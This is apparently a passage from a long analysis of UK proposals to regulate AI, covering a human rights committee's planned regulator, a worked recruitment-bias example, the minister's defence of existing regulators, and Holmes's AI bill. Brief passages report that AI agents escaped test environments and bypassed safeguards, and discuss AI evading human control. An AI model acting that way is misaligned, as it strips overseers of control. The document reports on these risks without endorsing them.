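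The ban on emotional inference has the opposite problem, since it has no qualifying word. It would catch software that scores job applicants on how enthusiastic they look, which seems to be the kind of use the committee has in mind. Read literally, it would also catch an app that helps autistic people interpret other people's expressions. The committee's press notice is more tentative. It calls subliminal techniques, profiling and biometric data "potential areas for action" and leaves out emotional inference.

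The committee wants a public consultation on the details, which would collect opinions on questions like these but not settle them. MPs and peers could amend the final list line by line if it went into the Act. If ministers set it later by regulations, it would be quicker to update, but Parliament could normally only accept or reject it whole.

### The ban on very powerful AI

The committee would also ban developing or providing very powerful AI systems "which risk causing widespread and very serious harm", in the words Rijo quotes. Such harm would include "the capacity to evade effective human control". The committee gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. Researchers disagree about how to define artificial general intelligence, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

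This prohibition differs from the others because a company would break the law by training a banned superintelligence, even if nobody outside the laboratory ever used it. A company that sells software for reading emotions, by contrast, would break the law by supplying it for that use. The regulator would therefore have to know what AI companies were training long before they had anything to sell. In the UK that would affect Google DeepMind above all, since it does much of its research in London.

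The wording also allows two different bans. It might cover all artificial general intelligence, on the assumption that any such system risks widespread harm. Or it might cover only the systems that carry this risk, in which case a developer could go ahead if it convinced the regulator that its system was safe. The second version is close to a very strict form of prior approval. The phrase "which risk causing" slightly favours the second reading, but the committee offers general intelligence and superintelligence as plain examples of what it would ban, which favours the first.

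The phrase "evade effective human control" will also need a definition. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. If such an escape counts as evading control, the ban might cover systems that companies already sell. If a system must stay out of control after people have tried to stop it, the regulator might learn that it was illegal only when it was too late to act.

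Most of the inquiry dealt with ordinary matters such as facial recognition and benefits. But in December 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights also took evidence on superintelligence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has long argued that people could not control it. The session opened with Stephen Hawking's warning that a machine able to redesign itself would leave behind humans, who evolve slowly.

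The recommendation resembles Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction, drew up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel was due to present it on 8 September, the day before the committee agreed its report. The committee's proposal differs from the bill in that its ban is part of a much wider regime and has the support of a cross-party committee.

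The ban is also the part of the committee's plan that ministers seem least likely to accept. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that they had already decided not to back Sobel's bill, although they were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. A government could reject the ban and still adopt the rest of the plan, since the rules for recruitment and policing don't depend on it.

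### Approval, due diligence and disclosure

Some AI systems would be legal but pose a high risk to human rights. The committee recommends that nobody be allowed to supply or use these systems until the regulator has authorised them.

Approving the supply of a system and approving its use are separate decisions. The regulator could find a facial recognition program accurate and let the vendor sell it without deciding whether a particular police force should use it at a demonstration. If every force had to apply separately, the regulator could look at each force's plans, but it would have far more applications to handle. Updates would add to the work, because AI companies change their models often and the regulator would have to say which changes were big enough to need a new application.

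Everyone in the supply chain would also have a legal duty of due diligence, which would require them to look for, prevent and reduce risks before and during use. The duty would vary with an organisation's role and how serious the risk is. The committee calls the EU AI Act a "useful point of departure" for working out these duties, though Sobel thinks no country currently has a suitable approach to AI. Rijo describes the duties as applying to high-risk systems, whereas the press notice applies them to the supply chain generally, so it is not clear whether the maker of a shopping assistant would have any such duty.

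A duty like this concerns how an organisation behaves, so a vendor that tested its program carefully might have complied even if it missed a fault, while one that tested nothing would be in breach even if its program turned out to be fair. The committee complains that developers use contracts to pass liability to their customers. A developer could not sign away this duty to the regulator unless the Act allowed it, though it might still make the customer promise to cover the cost if something went wrong.

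Transparency duties would apply throughout a system's life. An organisation using AI that significantly affects people would have to tell them so and give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". The duty depends on the system's effect, so it should apply even where a human makes the final decision, which would close the gap Lefley described.

An explanation of what a system is for doesn't have to include the reasons for a particular result. "We use software to rank applications by how well they match the job" might satisfy the wording Rijo quotes. An applicant would learn from this that she had a decision to question, but not why she ranked 214th. She would have to rely on data protection law for that, and the committee also wants to strengthen that law's rules on automated decisions.

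### Existing regulators and AISI

The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises existing regulators mainly for being unable to act before a system's release, and the new body would fill that gap. Neither the committee's press notice nor its summary proposes removing any law from an existing regulator's remit, and the summary's emphasis on coordination suggests that the committee expects these regulators to continue alongside the new one.

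The new regulator might coordinate other regulators only by passing on complaints and arranging meetings, much as the DRCF's members already do for themselves. It might also have a stronger role, such as writing a code that the ICO and the EHRC had to follow when they dealt with AI. The committee wants a body that sets policy and has "strong powers", which suggests the stronger role, but those powers are for holding AI providers to account. Parliament would need to grant power over other regulators separately and explicitly.

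AISI presents a different problem because it has expertise the new regulator would badly need. The committee discusses AISI under its own heading, straight after the regulator, so it evidently considers the institute's future a separate question. In its press notice, the committee objects to AISI's lack of legal powers but does not set out a remedy.

Parliament could move AISI into the regulator, keep it separate and have it run tests for the regulator, or give it legal powers of its own. Starmer's government planned something that sounded like the third option. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a promise to put the institute on a "statutory footing", which ministers said would strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. An Act of that kind could have made AISI permanent without obliging any company to give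 it access, in which case the committee's objection would still have applied.

Any link with a regulator would probably change how developers treat AISI. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. A company may be less willing to show an unreleased model to government scientists if they report to a body that can ban the model. With a legal right of access, AISI would no longer need the company's goodwill to examine the model, but it might still need that goodwill to learn what the company's staff were worried about.

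The institute also covers only part of the committee's agenda. When ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias. The institute could help the new regulator judge whether a powerful model might escape human control, but another body would have to check whether recruitment software treats women fairly.

### A constructed example: the recruitment screener

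In this hypothetical example, an American company trains a foundation model. A software company in Leeds adapts it to rank job applicants and sells the resulting program to 40 employers. One of them, a retailer, receives 1,000 applications for a management scheme, half of them from women. A manager reads only the 100 applications that the program ranks highest, 70 of which are from men. The manager therefore reads 14% of the men's applications and 6% of the women's.

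The fault began with the American model, which had learned to treat gaps in employment as a bad sign. More women than men have such gaps, often because they have looked after children. Nobody at any of the three companies intended this or knows about it.

| Organisation | What the law requires today | What the proposal would add | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Data protection duties, where UK law covers its use of personal data | Due diligence suited to a general model, and information for companies that build on it | Today: the ICO, on personal data. Proposed: the AI regulator as well |
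| Leeds vendor | Data protection duties for any real CVs it uses in training, and whatever its contracts promise | Approval before sale if the program counts as high-risk, and tests for unequal results | Today: mainly the ICO. Proposed: the AI regulator could refuse approval or withdraw the program |
| Retailer | No unlawful discrimination, an assessment of the data protection risks, and safeguards for decisions that software makes alone | Checks before and during use, and a notice telling applicants about the program | Today: the ICO, the EHRC and employment tribunals. Proposed: the AI regulator as well |

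The American company already has some duties. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that data protection law requires developers to be open about how they collect and use personal data (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). So the company may have to publish a privacy notice, but it does not have to find out whether its model penalises applicants for career breaks. Under the committee's plan it would have to look for such risks, though it could fairly reply that it did not know anyone would use the model for recruitment. A reasonable duty might be to test for common forms of bias and tell customers what it found. Even that would be difficult to enforce against a company in California.

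The proposal would make the biggest difference in the Leeds case. Today the vendor can sell its program without approval. The Equality Act could make it liable if it knowingly helped the retailer to discriminate, but it doesn't know that the program discriminates. If recruitment software needed approval, as the EU's classification of it as high-risk suggests it might, the vendor would first have to show the regulator its results for men and women. Those results would reveal the gap between 14% and 6%, and the vendor could then correct the program before any of its 40 customers used it.

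If the fault appeared after the regulator had approved the program, the regulator could order the vendor to withdraw it, and all 40 employers would have to stop using it. An employment tribunal can order compensation for an applicant and recommend changes at the firm she sued, but it cannot take a product off the market.

The retailer is already responsible for discrimination, and the proposal would not change that. It would also have to check the program's results while using it and tell applicants that software had ranked them. The present law is hard to apply here because the manager read only 100 of the applications. The retailer may say that a human was therefore involved, but the program seems to have made the decision alone for the other 900 applicants, whose applications nobody read. The clearer rules on human involvement that the committee wants would help in this case.

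As Birtwistle pointed out, no regulator is in charge of recruitment. The ICO and the EHRC could each investigate the retailer, but each would first need a reason to suspect it.

Today, a woman whom the program ranked 600th receives a rejection and thinks no more about it. Under the proposal, she would learn that software had ranked her, and she could report her suspicions to the AI regulator. The regulator could compare her report with others, obtain the figures for all 40 employers and make the vendor fix the fault. To get compensation, she would probably still have to go to a tribunal under the Equality Act. The regulator's findings would make her case much easier to prove if it published them in time for her to bring a claim.

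Even after the vendor removed the bias and the regulator approved the program, the retailer could add its own instruction to prefer applicants with "unbroken experience". The program in use would then differ from the one the regulator approved, so the duties the committee would place on deployers matter even when a product has passed its tests.

### Matters still to settle

The committee's summary and press notice give the regulator many jobs but don't specify a budget. Among existing regulators, Ofcom charges fees to the companies it regulates, the ICO collects an annual fee from organisations that use personal data, and the EHRC depends on a government grant. An AI regulator could charge for approvals, but small vendors would feel the cost most, and the fees would not pay for monitoring low-risk systems that never needed approval. In November 2026, campaign groups including JUSTICE and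 Big Brother Watch wrote to the prime minister asking for an oversight body with enough capacity, power and resources, but they gave no figure for its funding (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026).

The committee also does not say there how large the penalties should be. Under data protection law, the ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. The EHRC cannot issue fines. A percentage of turnover would matter to a large American developer, while a fixed sum might not. For the Leeds vendor, losing approval for its only product could be worse than any fine.

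The type of appeal open to a company that lost its approval would affect how bold the regulator could be. A tribunal hearing an appeal against an ICO fine can reconsider the facts and substitute its own decision. Appeals against Ofcom's online safety decisions are narrower, and the tribunal mostly considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully. It is unclear whether people affected by an AI system could appeal. A vendor would probably challenge a refusal, but nobody would challenge a mistaken approval unless the Act gave others, such as trade unions or charities, the right to do so.

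The regulator's power over government departments is a bigger uncertainty, given how many of the committee's examples come from the public sector. The press notice refers to holding "AI providers" to account, which might not include a department that merely uses a system it has bought. The report's summary is broader and calls for strong sanctions against "companies and organisations" that damage human rights through their use of AI. An Act binds the Crown, and so government departments, only if it does so expressly or by clear implication. Even then, fining the DWP would mostly move public money between accounts, so an order to stop using a program would probably be more effective. In their letter, the campaign groups ask for no exemptions that would weaken people's protection. Ministers would almost certainly want one for the intelligence agencies, similar to the Framework Convention's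 national security exclusion.

Devolution complicates the proposal for a single regulator. Data protection is a matter for Westminster, but the Scottish Parliament controls policing, health and education. By convention, Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. Northern Ireland has its own equality and employment laws, so the retailer in the example would face different discrimination law if it recruited in Belfast. The Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps some EU law in force in Northern Ireland and protects certain rights, also applies there. The Joint Committee on Human Rights received written evidence from the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commissioner on what that agreement might mean for AI. A UK-wide regulator might have to apply slightly different rules in Northern Ireland and England.

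Finally, somebody has to decide what happens when two regulators disagree. The AI regulator might approve the Leeds company's program after checking its results by sex, and the EHRC might later conclude that it discriminates against disabled applicants. The vendor and the retailer would both say that the state had approved the program as safe. Parliament could make approval a defence, which would reassure businesses but leave the disabled applicant worse off than she is today. If approval gave no protection, the retailer would still have to do its own checks and could be sued over an approved program.

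## The government's case for leaving AI to existing regulators

The government has not yet replied to these proposals. The fullest account of its position is the evidence that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave on 25 February 2026, before the committee had drafted its report. Keir Starmer was prime minister then, and although Andy Burnham had replaced him by September, Narayan kept the AI brief. Narayan's words come from an uncorrected transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

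Narayan argued, in rough outline, that AI is a general-purpose way of processing data, so the law should treat it like any other method and concentrate on the harm it does. In Narayan's view, the regulators who know a sector or a type of harm can do that best, and Parliament can fill specific gaps in their powers. Narayan also argued that, because the technology changes quickly, the government should try out new rules in supervised trials before making them permanent.

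Lord Alton, who chaired the session, began with the common criticism that the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, puts innovation ahead of effective regulation. An earlier witness had complained that the plan did not mention human rights, according to UK Parliament's record of the inquiry. Narayan replied that people would take up AI only if they trusted it, and that he was more interested in where innovation and safety overlap than in trading one off against the other. The committee agrees with him about trust but doubts that the present law can create it.

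### The same law for every technology

Narayan said that legal responsibility is the same for AI as for "linear regression technology, or other statistical methods". Linear regression is a method of fitting a straight line to data, and is about two hundred years old. If an employer used it to rank job applicants and it marked women down, the employer would be as liable for discrimination as if the latest AI model had done the same. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, quoted the written evidence from Narayan's department: "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". Narayan confirmed that this included government departments.

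An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide what counts as AI, so nobody can escape the law by arguing that a simple program falls outside the definition. Narayan could not remember whether a DWP program for spotting possible benefit fraud, which had produced discriminatory results, was AI or an ordinary regression. It made no difference to the claimants, and the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups, applies either way.

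But the duty did not stop the DWP from using the program. Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative member, told the minister that the government had learned of the problem because campaign groups challenged it. Narayan concluded that departments must properly enforce the standards and contract terms they already have. That is sensible, though it leaves each department largely responsible for checking its own compliance.

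Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who then chaired the Commons science and technology committee, attended as a guest and challenged the comparison with statistics. She joked that Narayan might crash the AI market by describing the technology as mere analysis. He said people should not think of it as "some radically new magical thing". Onwurah accepted that the technology might not be radically new but said its impacts were, and Narayan agreed.

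That was a bigger concession than it sounded, because if the effects are new, the same statute can protect people less well than it used to, as in the example of the biased program that 40 employers bought.

Ministers also make exceptions to their policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. Narayan said they had created a distinct criminal liability for developers whose models can produce child sexual abuse material. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, pointed out in a Lords debate in June that the government was legislating across sectors on cyber security but had hesitated to do the same on AI safety (Hansard, 2026). So ministers accept rules aimed at AI developers, and rules that cut across sectors, when they think a particular harm is serious enough. The committee wants general duties that would apply without waiting for someone to make the case for each harm.

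### Regulators close to the harm

Second, Narayan argued that governments regulate better when they talk about specific risks. "AI bias" is hard to turn into a rule, but the EHRC can investigate a lender whose software turns down black customers. He had just returned from an AI summit in India and welcomed that its discussions had moved from abstract, long-term questions to harms that people suffer now, such as violence against women and girls.

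Narayan had made the same argument in writing. In November 2025 an MP asked about a duty on developers and deployers to disclose any biases they discovered in their algorithms or data. Narayan began his answer, as published by Parallel Parliament, by pointing to the range of rules that already applied.

In the June debate, Lord Watson of Invergowrie, another Labour peer, asked why ministers had dropped their 2024 promise to regulate developers in favour of "a weaker approach through targeted regulation at the point of use". He was mainly concerned about the most powerful models, whose dangers can arise before anyone uses them. Chakrabarti raised a similar point with Narayan about ordinary products, asking whether an AI system had to meet any mandatory conditions before an organisation could use it. He had no single answer that covered all the relevant laws, and said that most regulators check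 compliance after release.

Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need approval first. Narayan thought AI was much more like the internet, and he relied on AISI's testing to catch some risks earlier. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the committee's objection that this testing is voluntary. The internet is a fair comparison for a general model, which people use for almost anything. It fits a recruitment program less well, because such a program has one purpose and could be tested for it before an employer bought it.

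Checking afterwards also has a practical drawback. Sir Desmond Swayne asked what would happen to a public service if a regulator found that the AI running it broke the law. Narayan supposed that the ICO would take enforcement action while the service moved to another system. Swayne asked whether anyone had planned a back-up, giving military recruitment as an example, and Narayan agreed that this was important. Without a back-up, the regulator might have to choose between tolerating an unlawful system for months and interrupting a service that people need.

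The argument for existing regulators also depends on whether they can enforce the law. Murray asked whether people had adequate ways to get redress, and Narayan listed several: claims in contract or tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), complaints to the ICO, reports to online platforms, and employment law. Murray then asked whether these could cope with harm on the scale that AI makes possible. Narayan said he worried that offenders would automate faster than regulators could. He mentioned a new fund to build regulators' AI capability and said Ofcom had hired many more machine learning engineers.

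Narayan defended the Data (Use and Access) Act by pointing to the safeguards it had kept. When Murray asked how anyone monitored these safeguards in practice, the minister said that this was outside his field and promised to write. The gap was awkward because he had just told Chakrabarti that a great deal depended on the quality of enforcement.

The regulators' evidence gives him some support. Three weeks earlier, several of them had told the committee that their greatest difficulty was a lack of resources rather than statutory powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. More money for Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC might help more, and sooner, than a new body that would take years to set up, but it would not make any of them responsible for matters outside their remits.

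According to *AI*, a briefing by the charity Glitch, the government's Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen these regulators' duty to promote economic growth. Glitch argues that regulation should prevent human rights abuses instead. The stronger duty might make a regulator slower to investigate a fast-growing AI company. However, Parliament could impose the same duty on a new AI regulator, so this is more an objection to what regulators are told to do than to how many of them there are.

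Some people who share Narayan's preference for existing regulators want more legislation than he does. Lord Harper, a Conservative who served in the government behind the 2023 white paper, told the Lords that he opposed a single AI regulator but supported a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. That requirement would go at least as far as the "due regard" duty that ministers once planned. He wanted the Act passed quickly, to avoid the years of argument that came before the Online Safety Act.

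### The missing gap analysis

Parliament can fill gaps one at a time only if someone identifies them. In 2023 the Commons science and technology committee asked the government for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, later promised Onwurah's committee legislation to deal with any gaps. Onwurah asked Narayan whether the analysis was finished and what its findings were.

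He said that the government had looked for gaps harm by harm. It had found that the Online Safety Act might not cover some AI chatbots, and it had sought powers to bring them in. Onwurah replied that this was one gap. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He seems to have meant that nobody had carried out one overall review, because he then described reviews in separate areas. He said that regulatory regimes have regular evaluations and that he often spoke to the public and to civil society groups.

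Onwurah then asked whether every regulator had reviewed its own gaps. Narayan could not speak for regulators outside his department but offered to find out. He hoped the equality regulator looked at harms from AI as well as from other sources. She suggested that he was perhaps confident about the harms his own department dealt with but not about those in other sectors, and he thought that was right.

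She had no more success when she asked who was responsible for ethical standards in AI across government. Narayan said each department is responsible for its own, while the Government Digital Service, which supports departments' use of technology, sets common standards. He did not know what powers the Service had to enforce them. Another minister was in charge of AI in public services.

The government's method is defensible. A review of every use of a general-purpose technology would be enormous, and parts of it would be out of date by the time it was published. It might also turn up hundreds of theoretical gaps that never harm anyone. Starting from actual harm shows ministers what to deal with first, and in the chatbot case they acted fairly quickly.

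The committee's best reply to Narayan, which he did not really answer, is that this method works only for harms that somebody notices. He said that parents' testimony had helped persuade ministers to act on online safety, and that he and Kendall had met bereaved families. But the applicant whom a program ranked 600th and the benefit claimant who sees only her own review have no testimony to give, so a minister who waits for evidence of harm will not hear their complaints, however often he meets the public.

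Without a review covering all the regulators, neither ministers nor Parliament can tell whether existing safeguards are still adequate, so it is also hard to hold the government to its own test for legislating.

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee showed that a broader review is possible, at least for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A minister working through harms one by one could easily miss these three, because they concern how people find out about harms. A similar review of recruitment or benefits software would probably take longer, because the evidence is spread across many bodies.

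### The AI Growth Lab

Finally, Narayan argued that "static forms of regulation" may not suit how AI develops. His main alternative was the AI Growth Lab, a planned economy-wide sandbox in which participating companies would be exempt from some of the usual rules.

Suppose planning law required an official to sign off every small house extension. The Growth Lab might lift that rule in two councils for six months and let software approve the simplest cases. If the software made no more mistakes than the officials, ministers would have good evidence for changing the rule everywhere, and if it did badly, the damage would be limited to those two councils.

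Peter Swallow, a Labour member, asked whether the sandbox would take account of human rights. Narayan said that the government had consulted on "red lines", rules that no trial could relax, and that he had in mind human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property. Alton asked whether anyone would test the systems in a sandbox for risks to human rights. The government had not finished designing the lab, so Narayan promised to write when it had.

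Red lines may be difficult to draw because few rules are labelled "human rights". In the planning example, the official's signature looks like paperwork but may also be a neighbour's only assurance that someone has read her objection. A lab that protected the Human Rights Act but relaxed the signature rule could still leave her worse off.

The bigger limitation is that a sandbox attracts companies that existing rules are holding back. The Leeds company with the faulty recruitment program can already sell it without approval, so it would have no reason to apply. This makes the Growth Lab a poor way to find out where rules are missing, though it may well show which existing ones are unnecessary.

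The government and the committee are closer on whether fixed rules become outdated. That risk is partly why the committee wants to leave the detail to codes of practice. A code applies to every company at once, while a sandbox makes an exception for the companies that take part.

The government and the committee differ more over what Parliament should settle in advance. Narayan defended the looser rules on automated decisions by arguing that an Act should not prescribe where organisations may use such a new technology. When Chakrabarti asked whether any decisions about people should never be automated, Narayan said that some uses were unlikely to pass data protection law's tests of fairness and proportionality, but he did not name one. The committee would put a list of banned uses into law.

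### What Microsoft and Meta wanted

Executives from Microsoft and Meta gave evidence on the same day as Narayan and praised the UK's approach. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft called it "a sensible start", and Rob Sherman of Meta thought it was in some respects a model for the world, Computer Weekly reports. Both companies would have to comply with a new regulator, so their praise for the current approach is weak evidence that it protects people.

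The minister, Narayan, wanted rules to fit each sector, whereas Badanes and Sherman mostly talked about differences between countries. Badanes worried that varied national approaches could distract from the actual risks, and Sherman noted that Meta does not build a separate model for each country. Both asked for common international standards based on risk. By that reasoning, they would dislike a British regulator with its own unusual rules but might accept one that applied an international standard. Badanes also said that strong but proportionate regulation would help the public to trust AI.

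Neither executive proposed a legal framework for deciding who should pay when a chatbot gives harmful advice. Badanes thought accountability should lie "where there's meaningful control", which might mean with the developer, the deployer or a malicious user. This is very close to the committee's view that responsibility belongs with whoever can best prevent the harm. Sherman expected courts to look at several companies or people in each case, but the committee sees a problem with leaving the decision to courts because so few cases reach them.

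Other AI companies have since asked for more. Two days before the committee published its report, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed global regulation, industry-wide rules and independent monitoring of models during development. He also wanted companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Ministers can no longer assume that the big developers all prefer the present arrangements. But this does not amount to support for the committee's regulator, because Amodei's plan concerns the development of AI models and the committee would also regulate how a retailer or a police force uses them.

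### The government's response to the report

On the day of publication, a government spokesperson said that AI was "advancing at an extraordinary pace" and brought both opportunities and risks. In the remarks quoted by The News International, the spokesperson described AISI as the best-resourced institute of its kind and said it would help develop safeguards, but did not mention an AI bill or a regulator. AISI concentrates on advanced models and security, so citing its work hardly answered the committee's points about recruitment, benefits and prisons.

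Ten campaigners and researchers wrote to Burnham, copying in Narayan, three days after the deadline for a formal reply passed. The Open Rights Group published their letter on 1 December. They feared the silence reflected an approach that "systematically overlooks" the effects of AI on human rights. Governments often reply late to committees, and this one had changed prime minister during the year, so a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of that.

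The signatories asked for a bill that would place obligations on everyone from developers to deployers, ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, and ratify the Framework Convention. They also asked for an independent oversight body, but did not specify a single regulator. Three of them, including Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, had been witnesses at the inquiry, so the letter is stronger evidence of continued support for the committee than of new support.

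### Burnham's order of priorities

On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

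This is a marked change of emphasis from February, when Narayan was pleased that governments were talking less about distant risks. A general AI law is still no closer, because Burnham wants the international principles to come first.

Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which partly answers Onwurah's question about who is responsible for AI across government. A Cabinet committee can make departments work together and could order the gap analysis that Narayan had not seen, but it cannot investigate companies or hear complaints.

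The case for seeking international agreement first is reasonable, because the most powerful models come mainly from the United States and China, and a promise that only Britain makes will not keep them under human control. Microsoft and Meta would presumably welcome common standards too. But the argument is much weaker for a British council that uses software to screen housing applications, because Parliament can regulate the council without agreement from the G20.

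Britain has already signed an international agreement on AI, the Framework Convention. When Swayne asked Narayan what stood in the way of ratifying it, the minister saw no significant obstacles, only a very large amount of work. He said it was an open question whether the government would extend the convention's obligations to all private companies. Ministers could settle that now, without waiting for the Manchester Compact. If other countries do sign the compact, ministers will still need to decide which British body will receive the incident reports and carry out the independent checks.

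## Other proposals for a UK AI authority

Many people who want a new AI body disagree about what it should do, even when they cite the same evidence. Holmes (2026) argues for an AI bill and cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, gave the same figure in the Lords in June 2026, but Hansard records him saying that the public wanted a regulator "with enforcement powers". Holmes's bill would give its AI Authority very few enforcement powers, so the poll is better evidence for the human rights committee's plan than for his.

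Holmes wants a small organisation that would find gaps in regulation and get existing regulators to act consistently. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee) is mainly concerned with the companies that build the most powerful models.

### Holmes's AI Authority

Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has only nine clauses. At second reading, Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, told peers that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator". Clause 1 of the text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, would require ministers to create the Authority and gives it eleven functions. In outline, it would:

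- make sure that existing regulators take account of AI and that their approaches fit together;
- look for gaps in their responsibilities, and coordinate a review of laws such as those on product safety, privacy and consumer protection;
- monitor AI risks across the economy, new trends in the technology, and how well the whole system of regulation is working;
- support sandboxes and accredit independent AI auditors;
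- educate businesses and the public, and help UK rules work alongside those of other countries.

The other main clauses deal with principles and with duties on businesses:

- Clause 2 lists principles for the Authority, including the five from the 2023 white paper.
- Clause 3 tells the Authority to build sandboxes with other regulators for small trials with real consumers.
- Clause 4 would make every business that develops, deploys or uses AI appoint an AI officer, who would have to ensure that the business used it safely and without discrimination.
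- Clause 5 would make anyone who trains AI give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent. Suppliers would have to label AI products, and businesses would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems.
- Clause 6 would make the Authority consult the public over the long term.

Clause 1 of the bill would give the Authority, a public body, a legal duty to produce the gap analysis that Onwurah asked Narayan for in February. But if the Authority found that nobody supervised recruitment software, it could not order the EHRC to do so. The bill requires it to "ensure" that regulators' approaches align without giving it power to direct them, so it would have to persuade them or ask ministers to step in.

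Clause 2 also has limited force. It would put the principles on a statutory basis, as Holmes (2025) says in *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, but only the Authority would have to consider them. A vendor that never tested its program would not break clause 2, and the ICO could ignore the principles altogether. The short Act that Lord Harper wants would put the duty to consider them on existing regulators, which might change their behaviour more.

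The duties on businesses, by contrast, are heavy for a bill with such a light regulator. Clause 4 has no exemption for small firms, so a hairdresser who used a chatbot to take bookings would need an AI officer. Clause 5 would require a company that had trained a model on much of the web to account for all the third-party material it used. Ministers could soften this requirement by accepting implied consent, which people would have to opt out of, but Holmes reports that creators regard opting out as time-consuming and perhaps technically impossible.

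In the earlier recruitment example, an auditor of the Leeds company's program could discover that it favoured men. But the bill would only require the company to allow an audit, and it does not say who must order or pay for one. Holmes also notes that the ICO is gaining power under the Data (Use and Access) Act to compel technical audits, so part of this protection may arrive without his bill.

The rejected applicant might still never learn that software had ranked her, because Clause 5 requires labels for customers and she is not the retailer's customer. Holmes complained in his speech opening the June debate that young people were losing out on jobs "without even knowing that it is AI", but his bill contains no clear duty to tell them.

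The public sector is a bigger omission. The requirements for AI officers and audits apply to businesses, so the DWP would need neither. In his 2025 report, Holmes describes eight people affected by AI and explains which clauses could help each one. For the benefit claimant, he cites clause 2 and a separate bill, introduced by Clement-Jones, on public authorities' use of algorithms. Many of the human rights committee's examples involve the state, and Holmes's bill alone would do little about them.

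Ministers would keep a good deal of control over the Authority. They would write most of the detailed rules as regulations, which could create offences and fines. They could also change the Authority's functions or dissolve it after consulting and winning one vote in each House, even though its job would be to point out the government's omissions.

### What happened to the bill

The bill got further through Parliament than most backbench bills. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* dates its introduction to 22 November 2023 and its third reading in the Lords to 10 May 2024. Peers dropped the committee stage, which they normally do only when nobody has proposed an amendment, so the bill had an easy passage but no line-by-line scrutiny.

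Birketts' *Unpacking the UK's approach to AI regulation* reports that most speakers supported a regulatory body, but that Baroness Stowell thought regulation could create barriers to entry and so leave more power with the large technology companies. The AI officers and training records in Holmes's bill could create such barriers, because a big company can absorb those costs far more easily than a new one can.

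Labour, then in opposition, was friendly but noncommittal. At third reading, Lord Leong said there was consensus on the need for some kind of AI regulation, but that its "purpose, form and extent" needed more debate (Hansard, *Third Reading*, 2024). Twelve days later, Rishi Sunak called a general election. According to Holmes in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election*, the bill had been ready to go to the Commons, but it fell when Parliament closed.

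Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025. According to Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?*, the text had not changed, even though a new government had by then promised its own law. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after that first reading. Unfinished private members' bills lapse at the end of a session, and this one ended in spring 2026. Holmes does not appear to have introduced the bill a third time.

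He did secure the Lords debate of 4 June 2026, in which peers who wanted more regulation disagreed about how to regulate. According to Hansard, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector, and preferably a single regulator. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, thought that cross-sector rules did not suit AI in warfare. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission to think the subject through first, like the Warnock committee on embryology in the 1980s. Warnock reported in 1984 and Parliament legislated for a regulator in 1990, so a similar timetable for AI would produce a regulator in the mid-2030s.

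### The Business Committee's ten gaps

The Business Committee worked much faster than the human rights committee. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had to respond the same day, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* came out five weeks later, on 18 November.

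The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in UK law and practice:

1. The UK has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
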